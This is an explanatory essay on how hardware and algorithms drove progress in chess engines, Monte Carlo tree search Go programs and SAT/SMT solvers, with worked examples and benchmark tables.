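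Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

At 242 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds about 73 points (242 × 0.301). The Deep Blue team had planned its hardware on a similar assumption of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling.

The historical line is straight even though the curve for each engine bends, probably because programmers kept replacing engines whose gains were shrinking with new ones that made better use of the latest machines. If so, the 73 points measure the combined effect of hardware and software, and an unaltered program could not have kept up that rate for six decades.

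The study's check for coincidental trends gave a weak result for chess. The check compared changes in rating with changes in computing power from one observation to the next, rather than comparing their levels. The estimate dropped from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the changes in rating. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is strict, because it gives programmers no time to adapt to a new machine. They base their causal claim mainly on experiments by engineers in each field. For chess, matches like those with Houdini and Stockfish show that more computation makes a program stronger, but they don't support a constant gain of 73 points per doubling.

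Positions per second is also a poor measure of computation when programs do different amounts of work on each position. A program that examines half as many positions per second because it does more work on each would appear in the data to use half the computing power, even on the same computer.

### A learned evaluation

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula written by its programmers. Version 12, released that year, introduced an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). A neural network computes layers of weighted sums, with weights set by training on examples. A chess program that had to recompute a large network for every position would search very slowly.

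NNUE avoids most of this work in its first and largest layer. The inputs to that layer mainly record which piece stands on which square, and a typical move changes only a few of them. The program keeps the sums from the previous position, subtracts the weights for the moved piece on its old square and adds those for its new square. It then recomputes only the small layers that follow. Programs update the key for a transposition table on the same principle. When Stockfish's developers switched off this shortcut for NNUE in a 2023 version, the search slowed from 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and the engine lost about 68 points.

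The network brought the largest jump between any two recent versions, even though it requires extra work per position. On the same processor, Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 12 above Stockfish 11 by 168 points in games with 8 seconds a side, 105 points with one minute and 90 points with about two and a half minutes. The one-minute gain is worth somewhat more than a doubling of computing time.

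The developers also used computing power before play, to train the network that evaluates positions. They trained Stockfish 18's network on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a larger neural network. Chess programs thus gained from a better evaluation function as well as from deeper search, and large-scale computation had replaced programmers as the source of that function.

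In February 2024 the Stockfish project removed its last hand-written evaluation code in version 16.1, which gained up to 27 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17. It can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Later in 2026 Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points, with a redesigned network and new training methods.

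### Draws at the top of the scale

Rating points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, so gains of 40 or 50 points there are more significant than they look beside Houdini's 303. Regan notes that almost everyone who studies chess believes it is a draw with perfect play. As two engines approach perfect play, more of their games end in draws, even if one is much better at avoiding mistakes.

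This puts a limit on the Elo difference. Suppose a fraction D of the games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the others. Its score is 1 − D/2, and its lead is

400 × log₁₀((2 − D) / D).

If half the games are drawn, one engine can lead another by at most 191 Elo points. Schröder counted 89% draws in five finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which were played on very powerful hardware. At that rate, an engine that won every decisive game would lead by 38 points.

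Developers get around this by starting games from positions that already favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from balanced ones. Even from balanced openings, though, Stockfish 17 won 13,475 of the 35,840 pairs of games and lost only 131, with the rest level.

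The Stockfish project therefore also reports a measure that leaves out the level pairs. It is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, where a pair counts double if one engine won both games. By this measure, Stockfish 17 led by 221 from unbalanced openings and 205 from balanced ones, so the choice of opening made little difference.

Another way to avoid the problem is to measure how much extra time the weaker engine needs to draw level. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 when the newer engine had 10 seconds per game, and about 16 times as much when it had a minute. With the same increase in game time, the Elo gap from balanced openings shrank from 108 points to 72. The newer engine's advantage therefore grew in longer games when measured in computing time, although it seemed to shrink when measured in Elo. Part of the progress in chess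 software consists of making better use of large amounts of computation, which Christiano's proposed matches were designed to detect.

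## Monte Carlo tree search in Go and its plateau before learned evaluation

Go programs ran on the same ever-faster computers as chess programs, but for decades they played only as well as casual amateurs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected block of stones by filling the last empty point next to it, called its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

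### Why alpha-beta failed

A Go position has about 200 legal moves, compared with 37 in chess (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*). With that many moves, a computer a thousand times as fast can search only 1.3 plies deeper without pruning, or 2.6 plies deeper with perfect alpha-beta pruning. In chess, the same speedup with perfect pruning adds about four plies.

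The number of moves cannot be the main reason chess methods failed in Go. Go on a 9 × 9 board has about as many legal moves per position as chess and fewer possible positions overall. Yet Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that chess methods had failed to produce a program that could beat experienced players even on this smaller board.

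Go programs lacked a good evaluation function. Counting pieces gives a usable score in chess, but all stones in Go are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear until hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best known formulas evaluated positions at the level of a beginner. Quiescence search helped little, because most Go positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything.

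Programmers therefore relied on hand-written knowledge. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) describes a typical program of this period as having several thousand hand-made patterns, special searches for captures, and only a shallow, highly selective search of the whole board. Organisers measured progress by the handicap, the number of extra stones the program could place before the game. A program first beat strong young players with a 17-stone handicap in 1991, and another won with 11 stones in 1997. By 2000 no program had won with nine, the largest handicap in regular use.

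### Random games as an evaluation

In *Monte Carlo Go*, Brügmann (1993) proposed playing random games to the end, where counting the points gives an exact result. The program, Gobble, scored each move by the average result of all the random games in which it appeared. Gobble had almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but it was barred from filling its own eyes, which are empty points enclosed by a player's stones. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Without this restriction, the random games would rarely reach a sensible end.

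After 10,000 random games from an empty 9 × 9 board, the centre point had an average value of 5.2 points and the corners between 0.9 and 2.1. From these games alone, Gobble calculated that central moves are better openings on a small board. It played at about 25 kyu. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone.

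The average result of random games converges slowly, since its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If results vary by 100 points, it takes about 10,000 games to estimate a move's average result to within one point. Playing more games also doesn't correct the bias that comes from testing a move against random replies. If White makes a threat that only one of Black's 50 possible replies can stop, a random Black player misses that reply 98% of the time, so the threat looks excellent even though any competent opponent would stop it.

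### Monte Carlo tree search step by step

Coulom's 2006 program, Crazy Stone, dealt with this problem by combining the random games with a growing search tree. The method became known as Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, choosing the one with the best score for the side to move at each step.
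2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. **Playout.** It plays fast, mostly random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position it passed through in the tree.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. In the example of White's threat, the search eventually finds Black's one good reply and sends more and more playouts through it, so the estimated value of the threat falls.

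The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the best-known selection rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). In the form commonly used for Go, the score of a move is

w/n + C √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that tried the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total number of playouts from the position, and C is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for moves with few trials. Here is one selection with C = 1 and N = 100:

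| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries move C next, even though it has the lowest win rate, because ten playouts are too few to dismiss it. If C loses its next four playouts, its score falls to 0.86 and the program turns to B. A move that keeps losing is tried less and less often but is never ruled out. With more computing time, the program can therefore find a good move that started badly, which was impossible with the fixed filters of the early chess programs.

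Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows. They tested UCT on artificial game trees with b moves per position and a depth of d, where it needed roughly b^(d/2) playouts to find the right move, about the same growth as alpha-beta in its best case. Plain random sampling still made many errors after long runs. The proof gives little assurance for full-board Go, because the program visits most positions in its tree only a few times.

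In the backup step, a position's value could be the average over all its playouts or the value of its best move. Coulom compared both with the results of longer searches on 1,500 positions. After 128 playouts, the average was too low by 3.3 points, while the best move's value was too high by 37, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. After 262,144 playouts, both errors were below 0.6 points. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two values.

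### From Crazy Stone to Zen

Programs were soon searching the whole board successfully at full size, which Coulom had doubted would work. One of the first was MoGo, developed in France by Gelly and others. It revived Brügmann's idea of crediting a move whenever it appears in a random game, under the name rapid action value estimation (RAVE). In an example from Gelly and colleagues, Black plays a move immediately in only one of 12 random games, and loses, but plays it at some point in nine of the 12 and wins seven of those. The RAVE result gives an early estimate based on more games, but it misleads when timing matters, so the program gives it less weight as direct results accumulate.

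MoGo's playouts used small hand-written patterns, and the program learned larger patterns from expert games to guide its tree. When MoGo used RAVE, it played best with the exploration constant C set to zero, which removes the exploration bonus from the selection rule. Couëtoux and colleagues judged knowledge in the playouts and the tree much more important than the selection rule. At first, programmers could write a strong program without knowing much about Go, but by 2013 every strong program contained human expertise, and encoding it was again the main bottleneck.

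Monte Carlo programs were still much stronger than older ones. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts GNU Go, a free program of the older type, at around 10 kyu and reports that Monte Carlo programs reached 2 to 3 dan within a few years. On the KGS Go server, the strongest older programs had ranked at 6 kyu. Zen, a newer program, reached 4 dan there by 2011 and 6 dan by 2013, 11 ranks above the older programs. According to *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011), MoGo was the first program to reach dan level on the small board, where it also beat a professional in a fast game in 2007.

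### What extra playouts were worth

Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured how much additional computing power improved play by matching MoGo against a copy of itself with half as many playouts per move. The Elo figures below are calculated from their win rates with the same formula used for chess.

| Playouts per move | 9 × 9 win rate | Elo gain | 19 × 19 win rate | Elo gain |
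|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the gain from a doubling fell by more than four-fifths. Fuego, another strong Go program, also gained less from each successive doubling of its thinking time. The decline also occurred in the board game Havannah, where a program using 10,000 of its more elaborate playouts won only 52% of games against a copy using 5,000.

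Extra time seems to have helped less against other kinds of opponent. In 2006 Crazy Stone played GNU Go on the small board with 4, 8 and 16 minutes per game and won 25%, 32% and 36% of the games, so the two doublings of time gained it about 60 and 30 Elo points. Each match had only 100 games, so neither gain is certain, and Crazy Stone was a different program from MoGo. But Bourki and colleagues also cite a Monte Carlo program whose results against GNU Go stopped improving at very large numbers of playouts. Self-play can exaggerate progress because both copies share the same weaknesses, so the weaker copy does not exploit them as a human can by steering the game towards them.

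Adding machines had mixed results. On the full board, MoGo running on 32 machines won 95% of its games against MoGo on one machine and 63% against MoGo on 16. On the small board it won 76% and 52%, so going from 16 machines to 32 added almost nothing there. These machines regularly exchanged results for the most-visited positions. In another test, 40 machines that shared results during the search won 94% of full-board games against 40 that combined their results only at the end. Each playout is useful partly because its result helps the program choose the next one, and the program cannot use that result to choose playouts that run at the same time.

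### The plateau against professionals

In August 2008 MoGo beat a professional on the full board with a nine-stone handicap. Crazy Stone won with seven stones that December, and in March 2012 Zen beat the former champion Masaki Takemiya with four. Then progress in handicap games stalled. In March 2013 Crazy Stone needed four stones to beat Yoshio Ishida, another former champion, and at the end of that year Couëtoux and colleagues estimated that programs were still about four stones weaker than top professionals. These dates are only a rough guide to progress, because the record lists selected wins against different players and omits losses.

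Progress had slowed but not stopped. Zen's rank against amateurs was still rising, and MoGo still gained strength from the largest tested doubling of computing power. But hardware alone was unlikely to close the remaining gap soon. Crazy Stone's developer estimated in the forum discussion *Go questions* that a handicap of about five stones was worth more than 1,000 Elo points. At 60 points per doubling, gaining 1,000 points would take nearly 17 doublings, or about 100,000 times as much computing power. Even this estimate assumes that the gain per doubling stops shrinking and carries over fully to games against humans.

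### Why playouts misjudged fights

In a capturing race, two blocks of stones are trapped against each other, and each player tries to fill the other's liberties first. Suppose Black's block has eight liberties, White's has six, and it is Black's turn. Black has already won the race and should play elsewhere.

Random playouts do not reflect this. In a simple model where each side is equally likely to fill the next liberty, Black fills six before White fills eight in only 71% of playouts. If Black wastes a move by filling one of White's liberties, the figure rises to 81%. The useless move therefore appears to gain ten percentage points, and running more playouts does not remove the error.

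Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on two capturing races that a beginner could solve. In one, Black had two more liberties than White and needed to play elsewhere. MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 playouts, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. In the other, Black needed to play in the race immediately, and MoGo did so in 32% of trials with 1,000 playouts.

They then added a solver for capturing races. Giving a bonus to the solver's recommended moves raised the success rate in the urgent race from 32% to 79%, but in the race that was already won, this version chose correctly only 51% of the time with 30,000 playouts. Another version, which discarded every playout that contradicted the solver, never chose correctly in that position with the same number of playouts. The solver could predict who would win the race but not how the race affected the rest of the board. None of the modified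 versions beat the original MoGo in more than half of their games.

A deep enough tree would correct these errors, but races make the tree grow very quickly. A player can fill six liberties in 720 different orders, and the program examines many of them separately although they lead to the same result. People recognise the moves as equivalent and count the liberties instead. Several unfinished fights on one board make the problem worse, because a search of the whole board has to resolve them all together.

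Stronger playout policies did not reliably improve the program either, and Gelly and colleagues report that they can make it weaker. A policy that is strong but predictable repeats the same mistake in every game, so its errors do not average out. Balance between Black's and White's mistakes matters more than the strength of the policy.

Self-play can be misleading, which could explain why MoGo's scaling looked better than its results against humans, but not why the gains shrank within self-play. Biased playouts are a more likely cause of the plateau, since extra computation often failed to correct the bias. If they were the cause, a better evaluation should make extra search useful again.

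### Learned policy and value networks

By 2014 a policy network, a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible move, could choose good moves without any search. The Chess Programming Wiki describes one with 12 layers that beat GNU Go in 97% of games and matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined policy networks with a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. It used these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search that still ran playouts, and it averaged the playout results with the value network's estimates. In 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself. It replaced random playouts with a network that directly evaluated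 each new position the search reached.

The policy network also changes how the search spends its time. KataGo, an open-source program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), uses the same general approach. In programs of this type, the exploration bonus depends on the network's probability p for the move:

win rate + C × p × √N / (1 + n).

If the network gives the earlier moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, their scores with the constant C = 1 become 0.70, 0.61 and 0.45. The program therefore continues with A instead of turning to the least-tried move. Move C's score can still rise if its results improve.

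Search in turn improves the network, because KataGo plays games against itself and trains its network to predict the winner and the moves that the search favoured. A new network replaces the current one only if it wins at least 100 of 200 test games. Computing power therefore improves the network's evaluation through training, as well as the search during a game.

This kind of program kept getting stronger with more search at a much higher level of play. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes a reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. Doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to the reimplementation's final version. A smaller test in Laskos's *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines* used a version of Crazy Stone with a neural network. Doubling its time from five to ten seconds added 168 Elo points on a phone and 147 on a PC that was 10 to 12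 times faster. Each result came from 80 games, so the 95% margin of error is about 85 points either way.

These gains are several times the 60 points that MoGo gained from its largest tested doubling. The comparison is rough because a network evaluation takes far more computation than a random playout, and these are also self-play results. But the newer programs were already much stronger than MoGo, and strong programs usually gain less from each doubling, so the difference suggests that MoGo's evaluation had been limiting what search could achieve.

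AlphaGo also ran on much more hardware than most earlier programs, including about 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Later programs used hardware more efficiently. KataGo, for example, became stronger than the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

The best Go programs are now far stronger than any human. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5,135 Elo and the top human player, Shin Jinseo, at about 3,800. The programs can still misjudge positions that require exact calculation. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board with a long series of forced moves, and a single distant stone can decide whether the chase succeeds. ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them, although weak human players can follow them. Crazy Stone had also lost games because of ladders in 2006.

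Such errors are hard to find when no human is strong enough to judge a program's moves. Husna and Müller (2024) checked KataGo against an exact solver for specially constructed endgames. The solver divides the board into independent regions and can find the best move in some endgames with solutions longer than 60 moves.

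## SAT and SMT solvers, and what hardware contributed to them

Chess and Go programs rely on evaluations that may be wrong, and more search does not always correct the errors. SAT solvers do not have this problem, because a program can check exactly whether an assignment of true and false values to the variables satisfies a formula by reading through the formula once. Finding such an assignment, or proving that none exists, is the hard part. A formula with 300 variables has 2^300 possible assignments (about 2 × 10^90), and no known method is fast on every formula.

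### Backtracking with DPLL

Solvers read a formula as a list of clauses. A clause consists of variables or their negations, called literals, joined by "or". A satisfying assignment makes at least one literal in every clause true. Here is a formula with five variables and seven clauses:

1. not A or not D or E
2. not A or not D or not E
3. not A or D or E
4. not A or D or not E
5. B or C
6. not B or not C
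7. A or B

Setting B to true and both A and C to false satisfies all seven clauses, whatever the values of D and E.

DPLL, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, dates from the early 1960s. A DPLL solver picks a variable, tries a value for it and works out the consequences. If every literal but one in a clause is false, the last one must be true. Unit propagation means repeating this step until nothing more follows. If all the literals in a clause are false, the solver has reached a conflict, and it returns to the latest choice whose other value it has not yet tried. On the formula above, the search might go like this:

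- The solver sets A to true. Nothing follows yet.
- It sets B to true. Clause 6 then makes C false.
- It sets D to true. Clause 1 makes E true, which violates clause 2.
- It sets D to false instead. Clause 3 makes E true, which violates clause 4.
- It goes back and sets B to false. Clause 5 makes C true, and both values of D fail exactly as before.
- It finally sets A to false. Clause 7 makes B true, clause 6 makes C false, and every clause now holds.

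The solver met four conflicts, and the last two repeated the first two, because B and C had nothing to do with the failure. If the formula had 20 unrelated pairs like B and C, and the solver chose their values between A and D, it would meet about two million conflicts before it gave up on A. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more pair in the same time.

### Learning from conflicts

Marques Silva and Sakallah (1996), in *GRASP*, described a solver that works out why each conflict happened, a method that became known as conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). On the same formula, a CDCL solver begins as before, reaches the first conflict with A, B and D true, and then traces the conflict backwards. Clause 2 fails because A, D and E are all true, and E is true only because clause 1 requires it when A and D are true. So A and D can never both be true, and the solver adds this as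 clause 8, "not A or not D".

The solver then jumps back to the earliest point at which the new clause has a consequence. This is right after the choice of A, so the solver drops its choice of B altogether. Clause 8 now makes D false, clause 3 makes E true, and clause 4 fails. This time the trace leads back to A alone. The solver adds clause 9, "not A", and finishes as before, but after two conflicts instead of four. It would still need only two conflicts if the formula contained 20 unrelated pairs.

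This is why learning can help a solver get more done in the same computing time. A conflict in DPLL closes one branch of the search tree, while a learned clause with k literals rules out one in every 2^k assignments, wherever they lie in the tree. Clause 8 rules out a quarter of all assignments and clause 9 rules out half. Learned clauses also allow more unit propagation, so the work a solver has already done speeds up the rest of the search.

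In Marques Silva and Sakallah's tests, each solver had up to 10,000 seconds per formula. GRASP solved all 149 formulas about faults in a circuit in a total of 126 seconds, while POSIT, a solver without learning, solved 64. GRASP solved one formula that POSIT did not finish in 1.25 seconds, after 40 conflicts, and in one jump it went back over 24 levels of choices. But on ten formulas about parity, POSIT needed a total of 72 seconds and GRASP needed 9,844.

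A learned clause follows logically from the original formula, so adding it cannot make the answer wrong, but it can slow the solver down, because the solver has to store it and keep checking it. Marques Silva and Sakallah varied the maximum length of the clauses GRASP kept, from 0 to 100 literals. Raising the limit always reduced the number of conflicts, but the running time was lowest at around 30 literals and then rose. Modern solvers regularly delete learned clauses that they predict will be of little use.

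### Faster propagation and better choices

Chaff, released in 2001, made this method much faster. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) says that Chaff's developers designed it around the characteristics of the computer it ran on.

Chaff's first innovation concerned unit propagation, where solvers spend most of their time. A simple solver updates its record of a clause whenever any variable in the clause gets a value. Chaff watches only two literals in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause cannot force a value, so in a clause with 50 literals the solver can ignore changes to the other 48. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver replaces it with another literal that is not false. If there is none, the other watched literal must be true. Backtracking requires no change to the watched literals, because removing values cannot make them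 false.

The second innovation was a faster way to choose the next variable. At every choice, GRASP's standard rule counted how many clauses each value of each variable would satisfy immediately. Chaff instead keeps an activity score for each variable, which rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and decays over time. If scores decay by 5% after each conflict, an appearance 50 conflicts ago counts for about 8% as much as a new one. The solver picks the variable with the highest score, so it concentrates on the part of the formula involved in recent conflicts.

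MiniSat, which appeared in 2003, removed unnecessary literals from learned clauses and updated the activity scores more efficiently. Its short, readable code also gave other developers a base for their own solvers.

Activity scores are a metalevel device by Cox and Raja's definition, because the solver uses a record of its own search to decide where to search next. The solver changes its scores and clauses while it runs, but its code stays fixed, as did Deep Thought's rule for deeper search.

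### The Time Leap Challenge

The earlier comparison of old and new solvers on a 1999 and a 2019 computer covered solvers from 2003 onwards. Another version goes back to GRASP. For this version, Fichte and colleagues used a 467 MHz Pentium III and a Xeon running at up to 3 GHz. The difference in speed was larger than the sixfold difference in frequency, because later processors also do more work in each clock cycle. Each solver again had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

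The last three rows of the table show programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style without special tricks, so they give a cleaner comparison of the methods.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
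| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Knuth's DPLL solver | 6 | 4 |
| Knuth's DPLL solver with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Knuth's CDCL solver | 31 | 98 |

Fichte and colleagues compared three new solvers on an old computer with three old solvers on a new one. The new solvers did slightly better on average, solving 94 formulas against 80, but each group solved 124 when counting every formula that at least one of its solvers could solve. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which shares three authors with that study, later described algorithmic progress as dominant, but the results of the comparison are too close to support that.

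The effects of better hardware and better solvers also depend on each other, which the contest result doesn't show. On the 1999 computer, MapleSAT solved only four more formulas than GRASP, but on the 2019 computer it solved 119 more. Christiano's proposed chess matches were meant to detect this pattern. MapleSAT was the best of the three modern solvers on the new computer and the worst on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that its elaborate data structures, its policies for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware were responsible.

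Knuth's programs suggest that learning itself helps a solver benefit more from faster hardware, though it is not the only technique that does. On a faster machine, his CDCL solver solved three times as many formulas, while his plain DPLL solver dropped from 6 to 4. That drop may be an accident of the set-up, since a faster computer should not make a solver worse. His DPLL solver with preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search starts, went from 4 formulas to 45.

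### Why GRASP gained so little

GRASP also learned clauses, but it solved only three more formulas on the new computer than on the old one. Fichte and colleagues noted this but didn't explain it. There are at least three possible reasons.

GRASP's rule for choosing variables, which takes a lot of computation, could explain part of the result if reading through the formula at every choice kept the processor waiting for memory, because memory has sped up much less than processors have. The amount of computation alone would not explain it, since a rule that takes a fixed amount of work per choice makes a program slow on every computer, and a faster processor should still speed it up.

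The remaining formulas may also have been much too hard for GRASP. If the next one needs a thousand times as much work as the last one solved, a computer 20 times as fast doesn't increase the number solved. Two other old solvers, Satz and SATO, also improved little, from 7 to 9 and from 15 to 19.

Finally, some of GRASP's answers may have been wrong. Fichte and colleagues did not check the solvers' outputs, and a quick wrong answer gets the same credit on both computers. In the 2020 competition, Froleyks, Heule and colleagues disqualified six of 64 entries for giving assignments that did not satisfy the formula (*SAT Competition 2020*, 2021). Biere, Fleury and colleagues had to repair several old solvers that gave incorrect results because of built-in limits on what they could read (*The SAT Museum*, 2023). Some of these solvers had cut off long clauses without warning, so they were solving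 a different formula.

Results from the repaired programs make the third explanation more plausible. GRASP and zChaff performed about equally on the 2019 computer in the Time Leap Challenge. But in tests by Biere and colleagues on 300 formulas from the 2011 competition, GRASP solved 35 and Chaff solved 103. The formulas and the versions of GRASP were different, so this does not prove that GRASP's earlier total was inflated. Until someone checks those answers, its flat result is weak evidence about how much hardware can help a learning solver.

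The experiment has other limits too:

- Each solver could use only 512 MB of memory, even on the new computer, which had 128 GB. A few trials with 1 GB made little difference.
- The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Developers have often used this set for tuning, which may favour the modern solvers.
- Fichte and colleagues could test only old solvers that survived in working form. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, another successful solver of the time, would not run on a modern system.
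- Both computers ran recent operating systems, and the team rebuilt old programs with recent compilers where it had the source code.

Fichte and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other formulas or solvers.

### Past winners on one machine

The SAT Museum holds the hardware fixed and compares only the programs. Biere and colleagues collected past competition winners and other historic solvers, repaired them, and ran them all on the same type of 2016 processor with 5,000 seconds for each formula. These are some of the counts from their talk *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023):

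| Solver | Formulas from 2011 (of 300) | Formulas from 2022 (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm (1992) | 19 | 14 |
| GRASP (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 153 | 135 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| MapleSAT (2017) | 236 | 237 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 229 | 266 |
| Kissat (2021) | 245 | 284 |

Solvers improved slightly in most years, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came with preprocessing in the mid-2000s. The main form of preprocessing removes a variable X by combining the clauses that contain it, such as by replacing "A or X" and "B or not X" with "A or B". The solver does this only where the formula stays small. A later jump came from several additions, including local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time.

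Biere and colleagues built the museum partly to answer a claim by GRASP's two creators that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. The table gives some support to both sides. On the 2022 formulas, the most solved by any one solver in the table quadrupled between 2001 and 2008, then rose by another 50% by 2021. But equal gains in the number solved may not represent equal progress, because the formulas that remain unsolved tend to be the hardest.

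Two things could bias the museum in favour of new solvers. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all take part in the competitions or organise them. Developers also tune their solvers on formulas from earlier competitions. But no solver in the table could have been tuned on the 2022 formulas in advance, and the same general progress appears on all six sets of formulas in the study, which go back to 2002.

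The comparison also uses hardware that suits the newer programs, with up to 127 GB of memory. In the Time Leap Challenge, modern solvers had a much smaller lead on the 1999 computer. The same comparison on such a machine would probably show slower progress.

Progress also depends on the task. Biere and colleagues cite a study of solvers that larger programs call many times on related formulas. It found that the winners from 2016 to 2020 were mostly no better than MiniSat on problems where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

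### Recent competitions and how they check answers

The annual competitions still give each solver in the main track 5,000 seconds per formula on a single processor core. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, a version of Kissat, solved 327 of 400 formulas. SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the 2026 winner solved 276, while a parallel solver with 32 cores solved 300 in 1,000 seconds. Each competition uses a different set of formulas, so the lower total in 2026 does not mean that solvers got worse.

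The 2026 winner also shows that improvements still come from new algorithms. It combined Kissat with Satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries in a formula. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, many assignments come in mirror-image pairs. Satsuma adds clauses that exclude one of each pair, so the solver does not search both.

A satisfying assignment is easy to check, but a solver that reports that none exists has to supply a proof, and the clauses it learned can serve as one. To check clause 8 from the earlier example, "not A or not D", a checker assumes the opposite, that A and D are both true. Clause 1 then makes E true and clause 2 fails, so clause 8 must hold. The checker checks each learned clause this way in order and adds it to the formula, until unit propagation alone produces a contradiction. This requires no search and does not depend on the solver being correct.

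This kind of checking is reliable but can take a long time. The 2025 competition allowed 45,000 seconds to check a proof, nine times the solver's limit, and counted a formula as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Codel and colleagues say that checking usually takes about as long as solving, although one proof format is much faster to check.

### From SAT to SMT

Many practical problems involve numbers, arrays or the fixed-length strings of bits that computers use as numbers, called bit-vectors. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver handles these by connecting a SAT solver to specialised programs called theory solvers. Suppose x and y are whole numbers and the problem is:

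(x > 3 or y > 3) and x + y < 4 and y ≥ 1.

The SMT solver first replaces each comparison with a true/false variable:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | x > 3 |
| Q | y > 3 |
| R | x + y < 4 |
| S | y ≥ 1 |

The SAT solver is given only "(P or Q) and R and S". R and S must be true, and it might then set P to true as well. The arithmetic solver receives the comparisons that P, R and S stand for, which are x > 3, y ≥ 1 and x + y < 4. It adds the first two to get x + y > 4, which contradicts the third, so it returns a new clause, "not P or not R or not S".

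The SAT solver treats this like any other learned clause. Since R and S are true, P must be false, and the first clause then makes Q true. The arithmetic solver now has to find numbers with x ≤ 3, y > 3, y ≥ 1 and x + y < 4. It finds x = −1 and y = 4, which solves the problem.

The arithmetic solver never handles "or", because the SAT solver always gives it a plain list of comparisons. The SAT solver does not reason about numbers, but when the arithmetic solver finds a contradiction, the SAT solver can reuse it throughout the rest of the search. In practice, the theory solver often checks a partial assignment before the SAT solver completes it, so the search can abandon a bad branch early.

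For bit-vectors, SMT solvers often translate the whole problem into clauses instead. Each bit becomes a variable, and the clauses describe the circuit that would do the addition or comparison. At least some improvements in SAT solving therefore carry over directly. Biere and colleagues cite a comparison on bit-vector problems in which SAT solvers from 2019 did better than MiniSat, though they ranked differently than in the SAT competition.

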